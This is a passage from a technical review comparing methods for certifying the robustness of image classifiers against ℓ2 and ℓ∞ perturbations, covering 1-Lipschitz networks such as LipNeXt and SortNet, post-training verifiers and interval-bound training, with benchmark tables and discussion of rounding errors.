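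The difference matters most for a classifier in use, because new images keep arriving. At 14.27 seconds per image, one verifier can certify about 6,000 images a day, and at 49.05 seconds it can certify about 1,800. Verification after training makes more sense for a study of a few hundred images or for a network that can't be retrained.

### The largest networks so far

*SDP-CROWN* and Chiu and colleagues both put the practical limit of full semidefinite verifiers at roughly 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers and GPUs. Their running time grows with about the cube of the number of neurons, so 65,000 neurons would take about 275 times as long as 10,000. SDP-CROWN did handle a network with 65,000 neurons, the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, which has 2.47 million parameters.

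However, ConvLarge is a regularised network. The largest ordinary networks in Chiu and colleagues' comparison have 9,316 neurons and about 215,000 parameters. Bound propagation without semidefinite programming can process networks with millions of neurons, as they point out, but its ℓ2 bounds are too loose even for most of the small networks they tested.

LipNeXt has two billion parameters, about 800 times as many as ConvLarge and 9,300 times as many as the largest ordinary networks in that comparison. Its certificate needs no separate calculation that grows with the network, so the network's size is limited by what one can train. The product bound scales nearly as easily for Lipschitz-regularised networks.

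These figures show what researchers have tried, and the limits may change. Parameter count is also a poor measure of usefulness, since a 1-Lipschitz network may need many more parameters than an ordinary one to classify equally well. But of these ℓ2 methods, only certificates based on layer norms have been demonstrated on ImageNet-sized networks.

### Does the cheap certificate survive rounding errors?

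The proof that a 1-Lipschitz network is robust assumes exact arithmetic and layers whose norms do not exceed one. Neither assumption holds exactly on a computer, so an attacker who can choose the image could look for one whose computed margin is just above the required value but whose true margin is just below it.

Boissin and colleagues test their layers by computing singular values, and accept deviations from 1 of 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. If each of 32 layers had a largest singular value of 1.005, the product would be 1.17, and a certificate computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1 would overstate the radius by 17%. With 1.0001 per layer, the overstatement would be 0.3%.

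One can correct for this after training. For any weight matrix W, the square of the largest singular value is at most

1 + ‖WᵀW − I‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Unlike the result of power iteration, this is always an upper bound. Dividing the certified radius by the product of these bounds makes the certificate valid again, apart from rounding in the calculation itself.

Rounding in the forward pass is a separate problem. Because bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, rounding can change a value by up to one part in 256. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of 27.7. If a layer preserves that length and the computer rounds its output to bfloat16, the error vector can be up to 0.108 long. Later 1-Lipschitz layers cannot lengthen it, so it can change the lead of one class over another by at most √2 × 0.108 = 0.153. The certificate has to allow for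 this error at both the original and the perturbed image, so this one layer requires an extra margin of 0.31. That is more than the 0.2 needed to certify the benchmark radius of 36/255 in exact arithmetic.

Real rounding errors largely cancel, but a proof has to cover this worst case, so it should not rely on a forward pass in bfloat16. With 32-bit numbers, the allowance for the same layer is about 0.000005, although rounding inside the matrix multiplications adds to it. Training in bfloat16, as Hu and colleagues do, is not a problem if one checks the final weights and computes the certificates in higher precision.

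Programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding. Boissin and colleagues found that the original code for the Householder activation, which reflects pairs of values, lacked a factor of 1/√2, so the activation had a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the true constant could be up to 32 times the assumed one. They found the mistake by computing Jacobians at random and optimised inputs. Such tests can reveal a violation but cannot prove there is none. A machine-checked proof of the certification code can rule out mistakes of this kind, but it must also cover rounding.

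Verifiers that run after training also have numerical problems. In an ordinary network, later layers can amplify an early rounding error by up to the product of their norms. Semidefinite solvers also stop at approximate solutions, which may slightly violate the constraints. SDP-CROWN and the affine-image method are less vulnerable to these problems because stopping their optimisation early makes the bounds looser but not wrong. They still need valid upper bounds on the spectral norms they use and enough precision in the final calculation.

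## Which approach leads on the ℓ2 image benchmarks?

1-Lipschitz networks have the highest published deterministic scores on all four standard ℓ2 image benchmarks. LipNeXt, which combines orthogonal matrices with spatial shifts, leads on each of them at the usual radius of 36/255. BRONet comes closest to it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) built BRONet from BRO layers in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*.

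The table gives CIFAR-10 percentages for networks trained only on the dataset's 50,000 training images. Hu and colleagues measured the LipNeXt figures and took the others from earlier papers.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 18 million | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
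| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

AOL is ahead of LipNeXt at radius 108/255, with a certified accuracy of 49.0% compared with 45.9% for the better of the two LipNeXt models. SLL is also ahead at this radius in Hu and colleagues' table, although they mention only AOL as an exception. AOL's clean accuracy is about ten points lower than the smaller LipNeXt's, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 is seven points lower.

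AOL's lead over LipNeXt at 108/255 probably has more to do with training than with the layers. In experiments with a small AOL network, raising the target radius in the loss lowered clean accuracy and raised certified accuracy at large radii. Each row of the table is one network trained with one setting, so a LipNeXt trained for a larger radius might overtake AOL at 108/255.

### Harder datasets and generated images

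CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and the same image size as CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. Some networks are also trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model. The next table compares the best results of BRONet and LipNeXt at 36/255, in per cent.

| Benchmark | BRONet: clean | BRONet: certified | LipNeXt: clean | LipNeXt: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 57.4 | 44.1 |
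| Tiny-ImageNet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | 49.3 | 37.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 61.6 | 49.1 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, with generated images | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |

The LipNeXts in this table are much larger than the BRONets. They have 256 million parameters on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, 512 million in the rows with generated images, and two billion on ImageNet. The BRONets have between 68 and 86 million.

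On ImageNet, the size of LipNeXt's lead depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Hu and colleagues describe LipNeXt as 3 points ahead of earlier work at 36/255, which matches its lead over an improved LiResNet that scores 38.3%. But their table also lists a BRONet trained with generated images, which LipNeXt beats by only half a point. That lead is narrow, since each score has a sampling error of about 0.2 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. LipNeXt was trained without generated images, but it has 23 times as many parameters as that BRONet.

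Hu and colleagues also tested on ImageNet at radius 1, a common radius in work on randomised smoothing. A separately trained LipNeXt certifies 22.4% there, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. That LiResNet has 51 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as the LipNeXt, and the comparison includes no BRONet. It is therefore unclear how much of the eight-point gain comes from LipNeXt's design.

### How firm are these scores?

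No deterministic score published since LipNeXt's appears to be higher. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) still describes Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the state of the art for ℓ2 perturbations.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports that its network, HyCAS, reaches a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75, compared with 26.1% for standard randomised smoothing. It also reports higher scores than LOT and SLL. HyCAS adds random noise inside a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 2, and its certificate applies to the average scores over that noise. In practice one has to estimate these averages by sampling, so the result doesn't belong in the same ranking as LipNeXt's. The radii also differ, since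 108/255 is only about 0.424.

LipNeXt's scores come from the researchers who designed it, and two details in their tables make independent reproduction desirable. The first is in the CIFAR-100 results with generated images. Each time the radius grows by 36/255, certified accuracy falls by between 9.6 and 12.7 points for the eight other networks in that comparison, but the successive drops for the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt are 8.4, 16.0 and 10.9 points. A loss that targets one particular radius could produce this pattern by pushing many margins just past the target, but the smaller LipNeXt doesn't show the pattern. The second detail is a contradiction in the scaling results, discussed below.

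LiResNet's original reported ImageNet score was 38.3% with generated images. Lai and colleagues got 38.4% with a LiResNet and images they had generated themselves. This is close to a reproduction, although the two networks may differ in size.

Rounding is another reason for caution. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier. The certifier computes in exact arithmetic, but the network's own rounding was enough to make the certificates false. Murray also showed that someone who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Nobody chooses a benchmark network's weights for that purpose, so the effect on average scores is probably much smaller. A strict proof still has to account for rounding, and Murray's method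 does so by bounding how much it can change the network's outputs anywhere in the ball.

### Verifiers applied after training

The best ℓ2 results for ordinary networks come from the affine-image method with branch-and-bound. They are hard to compare with the scores above because Chiu and colleagues tested much smaller networks at different radii, apparently on 200 images.

LipNeXt would have a higher certified accuracy than CNN-A-Adv, which appears to be adversarially trained, even if CNN-A-Adv were certified with a perfect verifier. CNN-A-Adv has a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 32/255, and a perfect verifier could raise that to at most 63.5%, its accuracy under attack. LipNeXt certifies 73.2% at the larger radius of 36/255 without generated images. The 63.5% was measured on 200 images, so its sampling error is about 3.4 points, and the difference of 9.7 points is nearly three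 times that.

CNN-A-Adv classifies 70.5% of the unaltered images correctly. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is slightly higher than this clean accuracy, though the difference is within the sampling error. The ordinary network is too weak a classifier to compete, which is unsurprising because it has about 215,000 parameters and the LipNeXt has roughly 1,200 times as many.

The comparison therefore rules out these particular networks but is weak evidence about ordinary networks in general. Among smaller networks, an ordinary network could even lead. The orthogonal Cayley network with the 6C2F layout, from the comparison of training methods, certifies 59.2% at 36/255, well above CNN-A-Adv's 49% at 32/255 but below its attacked accuracy of 63.5%. If most of the undecided images for CNN-A-Adv are robust, a better verifier could bring it level with the Cayley network, which has twice as many layers.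 The radii differ slightly, so the result would be close.

### The case for large ordinary networks

The strongest candidates among ordinary networks are large, adversarially trained ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues reported about 85% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 128/255. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy is 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255, so its certified accuracy at 128/255 can be no higher. The difference at 128/255 is therefore at least 29 points.

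The true difference may be smaller, since attacks can miss adversarial examples. But a verifier would need to certify only about two thirds of the images that survived the attack to match LipNeXt's 55.8%. On CNN-A-Adv and a similar network, CNN-A-Adv4, the affine-image method with branch-and-bound already certifies 77% and 79% of the surviving images.

However, those two networks are tiny, and the radius used was 32/255, a quarter as large. Linear bounds get looser as the ball grows or the network gets deeper. None of the verifiers discussed here has produced useful deterministic ℓ2 certificates for an ordinary network of this size. Randomised smoothing can certify large networks, but Hu and colleagues point out that it needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image and leaves a small chance of a false certificate.

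The two approaches may be much closer at 36/255. An image that is robust at 128/255 is also robust at 36/255, so the adversarially trained network should have an accuracy under attack of at least about 85% at the smaller radius. The best LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at that radius, and its accuracy under attack could be higher than that.

A 1-Lipschitz network can be more accurate under attack than its certificate guarantees. For the small Cayley network, attacked accuracy was 67.7%, which is 8.5 points above certified accuracy. For LipNeXt, attacked accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is 92.7% with generated images, so the gap is at most 11 points at 36/255. At 108/255 the gap could be as large as 37 points, a bound too wide to be informative. Measuring attacked accuracy for the largest 1-Lipschitz networks would show whether they are actually less robust than adversarially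 trained networks or whether the margin certificate underestimates their robustness.

### Data contributes the most

The table uses published results to roughly break down the rise in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from BRONet's 70.6% to 81.7%. Each row differs from the one above by a single change, except that the first change replaces the whole design, including the loss.

| Network | Certified at 36/255 | Change | Certified at 108/255 | Change |
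|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | 70.6 | – | 42.5 | – |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | 71.2 | +0.6 | 45.9 | +3.4 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 73.2 | +2.0 | 43.3 | −2.6 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million, with generated images | 79.2 | +6.0 | 54.9 | +11.6 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | 81.7 | +2.5 | 55.8 | +0.9 |

Generated images account for more than half of the improvement at 36/255 and most of it at 108/255. They help other networks about as much, adding 7.7 points for BRONet and 8.3 for LiResNet at 36/255, so the extra data explains the rise in scores but not LipNeXt's lead.

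The gain credited to each step depends on the order of the steps. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters lowers its certified accuracy, so some of the last 2.5-point gain comes from combining those images with a larger model.

Further gains from data may be harder to get. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. Lai and colleagues used four million generated images, which made the training set about 81 times as large, a little over six doublings. At 5 points per doubling, that would add about 32 points, but these networks gained only 6 to 8. Either generated images help much less than real ones, or the gain per doubling shrinks as the training set grows.

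On ImageNet, two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points. ImageNet's real training set is already much larger, so the same number of extra images adds proportionally less.

### Width helps, and depth may help less

To study model size separately, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXts on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certified them at radius 1. In one series they kept 32 layers and increased the width, and in the other they kept the width at 2,048 channels and added layers. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent.

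| Parameters (approximate) | Wider, always 32 layers | Deeper, always 2,048 channels |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9 | 22.4 |
| 128 million | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| 256 million | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| 512 million | 28.2 | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 30.0 | 26.8 |

Each doubling of the parameters through greater width adds 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off, while greater depth stops helping after 64 layers. But the last figure in the right-hand column is doubtful, because the network with 128 layers and 2,048 channels appears again with different results in a third series, where every network has a billion parameters. There its certified accuracy is 28.9%, and its clean accuracy is 50.1% instead of 47.5%.

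If these are two training runs of the same design, chance or an unreported setting can change the result by two points, which is more than doubling the width adds. If one figure is a misprint, depth may still help at 128 layers. In either case, 32 layers gave the best result at a billion parameters, although the five shapes in that series differ by only 1.4 points.

On the full ImageNet, going from one to two billion parameters doubled the training time per epoch and added 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1.

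Lai and colleagues give a theoretical reason that capacity matters. They prove a lower bound on a loss that penalises small margins, and the bound rises as the family of functions the network can represent gets smaller. A small Lipschitz constant limits that family, so they argue that such a network can't give every image a large margin. The bound is very weak at benchmark scale, though. It depends on the average length of the images divided by the target margin, and a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 27.7. With an error rate of 20% and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound is informative only for margins above about 277, while the benchmark radius requires a margin of 0.2. The scaling experiments are better evidence that these networks lack capacity.

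A network's design can matter more than its size. On Tiny-ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters reaches 32.0% certified accuracy, while an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters reaches 23.2%.

### Architecture, loss and tightness

At similar model sizes, LipNeXt leads BRONet at radius 36/255 by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 difference is about as large as its sampling error. LipNeXt also uses a different loss, EMMA instead of logit annealing, so the architecture may not account for all of the lead.

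Small design choices also change certified accuracy by about one percentage point. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 73.2% on CIFAR-10, but 72.3% without the step that resets its matrices to exactly orthogonal ones after each epoch and 72.1% without the learned position signal.

Lai and colleagues broke down their own improvement over LiResNet on ImageNet by changing one component at a time, without generated images:

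| Network | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| with the logit annealing loss | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| and ℓ2-norm pooling | 37.1% | 18.8% |
| and BRO layers (BRONet) | 37.6% | 19.6% |

The loss contributes 1.3 of the 2.3 points at 36/255. Replacing the regularised convolutions with exactly orthogonal ones contributes 0.5 points, which is consistent with the near-tie between regularised and orthogonal layers on CIFAR-10.

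All these scores still require a reasonably tight bound, since the product bound certified nothing on Chiu and colleagues' ordinary networks. But once training has made the bound fairly tight, making it exact seems to add little.

LipNeXt's padding experiment is a more direct test. When a shift moves values past the edge of the image, the network can either wrap them around to the other side, which preserves length, or drop them and fill the gaps with zeros, which does not. Both versions are 1-Lipschitz, but only wrapping keeps the bound tight at this step. With the position signal in place, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.2% with wrapping and 72.6% with zero-filling. On CIFAR-100 it is 44.1% and 43.7%. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the preserved length, but it is no larger than the sampling error on either dataset.

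## Does the ranking change for ℓ∞ perturbations?

The ranking depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a 1-Lipschitz design called SortNet has the highest certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, ReLU networks certified with branch-and-bound have much higher certified accuracy than 1-Lipschitz networks. However, the training loss of these ReLU networks includes a verifier's bound, so they are not ordinary networks.

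An ℓ∞ perturbation can change each of an image's n pixel values by up to ε, so its ℓ2 length can reach √n · ε. On CIFAR-10, this is 0.435 for ε = 2/255 and 1.74 for ε = 8/255. An ℓ2 certificate of that radius covers every allowed perturbation. The best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of the test images at ℓ2 radius 0.424, so it should certify nearly as many against ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, although it wasn't trained for them. ℓ2 certificates are much less promising at 8/255, because the best of the small AOL networks certified only 30.8% at ℓ2 radius 1, well short of the required 1.74.

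### Why standard 1-Lipschitz layers fail

One can control the ℓ∞ constant directly by requiring the absolute values in each row of every weight matrix to sum to at most one, and by using activations that act on one neuron at a time with slopes between −1 and 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that such networks cannot robustly compute even a logical OR.

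The OR of d bits is 1 if at least one bit is 1. Any two different bit strings are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest string is robust up to a radius of ½. A network with the layers just described can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d).

The proof for OR uses only the all-zero string and the d strings with a single 1. Switching bit i from 0 to 1 changes a first-layer neuron by its weight w_i. The neuron's absolute weights sum to at most one, so its absolute changes over the d strings also sum to at most one, and the activation cannot enlarge them. Each neuron in the next layer combines these changes using weights whose absolute values also sum to at most one, so the same bound holds for every later layer and for both class scores.

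The lead of one class over the other can therefore change by at most 2 in total over the d strings, and by at most 2/d for at least one of them. If the network classifies both that string and the zero string correctly, this change equals the sum of their margins, so one of the margins is at most 1/d. The ℓ∞ certificate is half the margin, so it is at most 1/(2d) for that input. For d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, this is about 1/24 of a brightness step.

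Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many bits are 1. They point out that nearly all pixels in MNIST digits are black or white, although image classification is not an OR over pixels.

The same argument shows that these networks cannot approximate the maximum of d inputs. The maximum rises by 1 for each of the d strings, but the network's output rises by at most 1/d for at least one of them, so its error is at least ½ − 1/(2d) on some input. Always outputting ½ gives an error of at most ½ on inputs between 0 and 1, so for large d the best of these networks is hardly better than a constant.

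Switching to another activation that acts on single neurons does not help. In ℓ2 networks, a 45-degree rotation turns absolute values into MaxMin, but ℓ∞ networks cannot use this rotation because each of its rows has an absolute sum of √2, above the limit of 1.

MaxMin avoids the impossibility result because it computes maxima directly, but it compares only two values at a time. Zhang and colleagues show that a MaxMin network with M layers, where M is at most log₂ d, approximates the maximum of d inputs with an error of at least ½ − 2^(M−2)/d. With four layers and MNIST's 784 pixels, this bound is 0.495. Earlier ℓ∞ work used at most four layers because deeper MaxMin networks are hard to train. On MNIST, such a network certified 79.0% of the test images at radius 0.1 and 2.0% at radius 0.3.

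### Neurons that measure distance or sort

An ℓ∞-distance neuron replaces the weighted sum with a distance:

y = ‖x − w‖_∞ + b.

By the triangle inequality, moving x by at most ε changes y by at most ε, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz for any w. If b and every entry of w equal −c, and no input is below −c, the neuron outputs the largest input. It can therefore act as an OR gate, and Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of these neurons can represent every Boolean function.

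Only the input farthest from its entry in w affects the output. SortNet uses the other inputs too. Each of its neurons computes

y = wᵀ sort(|x + b|), with Σ|w_i| ≤ 1,

where sort arranges the values from largest to smallest. If no entry moves by more than ε, neither does the k-th largest, so this neuron is also 1-Lipschitz.

Sorting separately for every neuron would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues fix the weights at w_i = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. The output then equals the expected maximum after setting each entry to zero with probability ρ. The k-th largest entry is the maximum exactly when it is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are set to zero, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). During training, the network can therefore set entries to zero at random and take the maximum instead of sorting. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron.

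On CIFAR-10, SortNet took about 14 seconds per training epoch on one RTX 3090, while the networks trained with interval bounds took 19 to 87 seconds. Certifying the whole test set took 8 seconds.

### ReLU networks trained with interval bounds

The competing approach starts from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range for every neuron. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then replaces negative endpoints with zero. IBP ignores correlations between neurons. For example, if two neurons both compute x + 1, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives it the range −2ε to 2ε when x is between −ε and ε.

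Using the largest half-width in each layer for all its neurons would give the ℓ∞ product bound. IBP keeps a separate width for each neuron, and a ReLU that stays off throughout the box has width zero. This is enough to solve the OR problem. Consider the score

ReLU(x₁ − ½) + … + ReLU(x_d − ½) − c,

which predicts 1 when it is positive. For any ε below ½, all the ReLUs stay off around the zero string, so the score is exactly −c. Around any other string, at least one ReLU outputs ½ − ε or more. With c halfway between 0 and ½ − ε, IBP certifies every string at radius ε. The product bound for this network is d, so the Lipschitz certificate would still shrink as d grows.

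IBP training computes the cross-entropy loss from the lowest margins that IBP allows. The resulting loss is never below the true worst-case loss in the box, and training on it alone costs a lot of clean accuracy. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at an attacked image, which never exceeds the worst case. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes several ways to combine the two:

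- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the losses, with weight α on the IBP loss.
- CC-IBP averages the margins and computes the loss from the result.
- SABR applies IBP to a small box that contains the attacked image.

Branch-and-bound verifies the network after training, so the certificates are valid even though these combined losses are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss. De Palma's settings for MTL-IBP weight the IBP loss at 0.004 for radius 2/255 and 0.5 for 8/255, so a little IBP is enough at the smaller radius.

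Verification mostly fails for networks trained without any IBP. De Palma trained a seven-layer network adversarially at radius 2/255. The network classified 73.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, but branch-and-bound, given up to ten minutes per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500. At 8/255, branch-and-bound certified none for the corresponding network.

De Palma then used these networks as teachers. His method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the new network's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. At 2/255, the new network has 70.7% attacked accuracy, slightly below the teacher's. But branch-and-bound certified 64.4% of the same 500 images.

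### Why a loose bound can train better

Researchers who replaced IBP with tighter linear bounds often got worse networks, even though tighter bounds sometimes improved training for ℓ2. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite two explanations in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem to optimisation, because tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous. CROWN, for example, bounds an unstable ReLU from below by the line z if its input range extends further above zero than below, and by 0 otherwise. For a range from −1 to u, the lowest value of this bound jumps from 0 to −1 as u rises past 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore change the bound abruptly. IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases.

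Mao and colleagues found that IBP training also makes IBP tighter on the trained network, while training with other relaxations does not. Training with the product bound had a similar effect for ℓ2.

With more careful tuning, a tighter relaxation can do better at a small radius, which contradicts Melis and colleagues' claim that tighter relaxations consistently do worse. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, which uses CROWN for the final bounds and IBP for the hidden layers. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP certified 60.9% and IBP 56.0%, and CROWN-IBP also had higher clean accuracy. At 8/255 the advantage disappeared, and the best CROWN-IBP settings reduced the weight of the CROWN bounds to almost zero by the end of training. The paradox therefore seems to apply mainly to larger radii, or to methods that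 use tight bounds throughout the network.

### Which approach leads at which radius

The table shows clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The CC-Dist figures come from De Palma and the SortNet figures from Zhang and colleagues. The other figures are retuned results from Kaulen and colleagues, who list two settings per method and benchmark. The table uses the setting with the higher certified accuracy.

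| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 | 25.7 | 18.2 |
| IBP | 69.2 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 | 60.9 | 52.5 | 34.4 | 30.8 | 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 | 64.4 | 54.9 | 35.0 | 40.6 | 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 | 39.8 | 30.7 |
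| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 | 43.8 | 27.9 |

The SortNets at 2/255 and on Tiny-ImageNet have a small ordinary network on top, which IBP certifies.

At 2/255, CC-Dist certifies 7.7 points more than SortNet and has almost 14 points more clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, MTL-IBP certifies 12.5 points more than SortNet. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist certifies 14.0% at 1/255, compared with 9.5% for SortNet.

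At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 40.4%, 4.9 points higher than that of the best ReLU network in the table. A better verifier could not close this gap, because CC-Dist's accuracy even under attack is only 36.8%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius. But De Palma's adversarially trained teacher has 41.6% accuracy under attack and 78.2% clean accuracy, so the difficulty may lie in training a ReLU network that is both robust and verifiable.

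SortNet's certificates are close to tight on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy under attack is only 0.9 points above its certified accuracy at 2/255 and 1.1 points above it at 8/255. The small orthogonal Cayley network had a gap of 8.5 points for ℓ2. SortNet therefore trails at 2/255 because it is a weaker classifier, not because the margin certificate misses robust images. All its layers are fully connected, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a convolutional design might suit images better.

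SortNet's scores date from 2022, while the IBP-based methods have been tuned for several more years. De Palma notes that generated training images improve SortNet further at 8/255. However, SortNet does not always do better at a large radius. On MNIST at 0.3, it certifies 93.4%, slightly less than the 94.0% that Kaulen and colleagues obtained with retuned IBP.

The newest ReLU method may already outperform those in the table. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains a network to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities on attacked images and adds an IBP loss. In a common set-up, this gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than matching hidden features, as CC-Dist does. They claim the highest certified accuracy on several benchmarks, but only among ReLU networks, so this does not show that AD-CERT beats SortNet at 8/255.

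Achieving the small-radius lead with branch-and-bound takes a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues took 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best.

### Clean accuracy against certified accuracy

Each IBP-based method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 tuning trials for each method on each benchmark, and kept a network unless another from the same method beat it on both measures.

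The best method then depends on how much weight each measure gets. On Tiny-ImageNet, SABR is better when clean accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP is better when certified accuracy does. One SABR network has 42.1% clean and 27.4% certified accuracy, compared with 39.8% and 30.7% for MTL-IBP, so SABR is preferable here only if a point of clean accuracy is worth more than about 1.4 points of certified accuracy. The pattern is similar but weaker on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP are best at high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, though all four are close. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based training has made little progress at this radius since it was introduced.

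They did not include CC-Dist, which beats that SABR network on both measures.

The choice between SortNet and ReLU networks depends less on these weights. At the two smaller radii, the best ReLU networks lead on both measures. At 8/255, the retuned SABR network with the highest clean accuracy beats SortNet by 1.2 points on clean accuracy but trails it by 6.1 points on certified accuracy.

All the retuned scores are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings on the test set. When they used held-out training images instead, CIFAR-10 results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Some of that drop could come from training on fewer images. De Palma also tuned on the test images, so differences of a few tenths of a point between IBP-based methods mean little.
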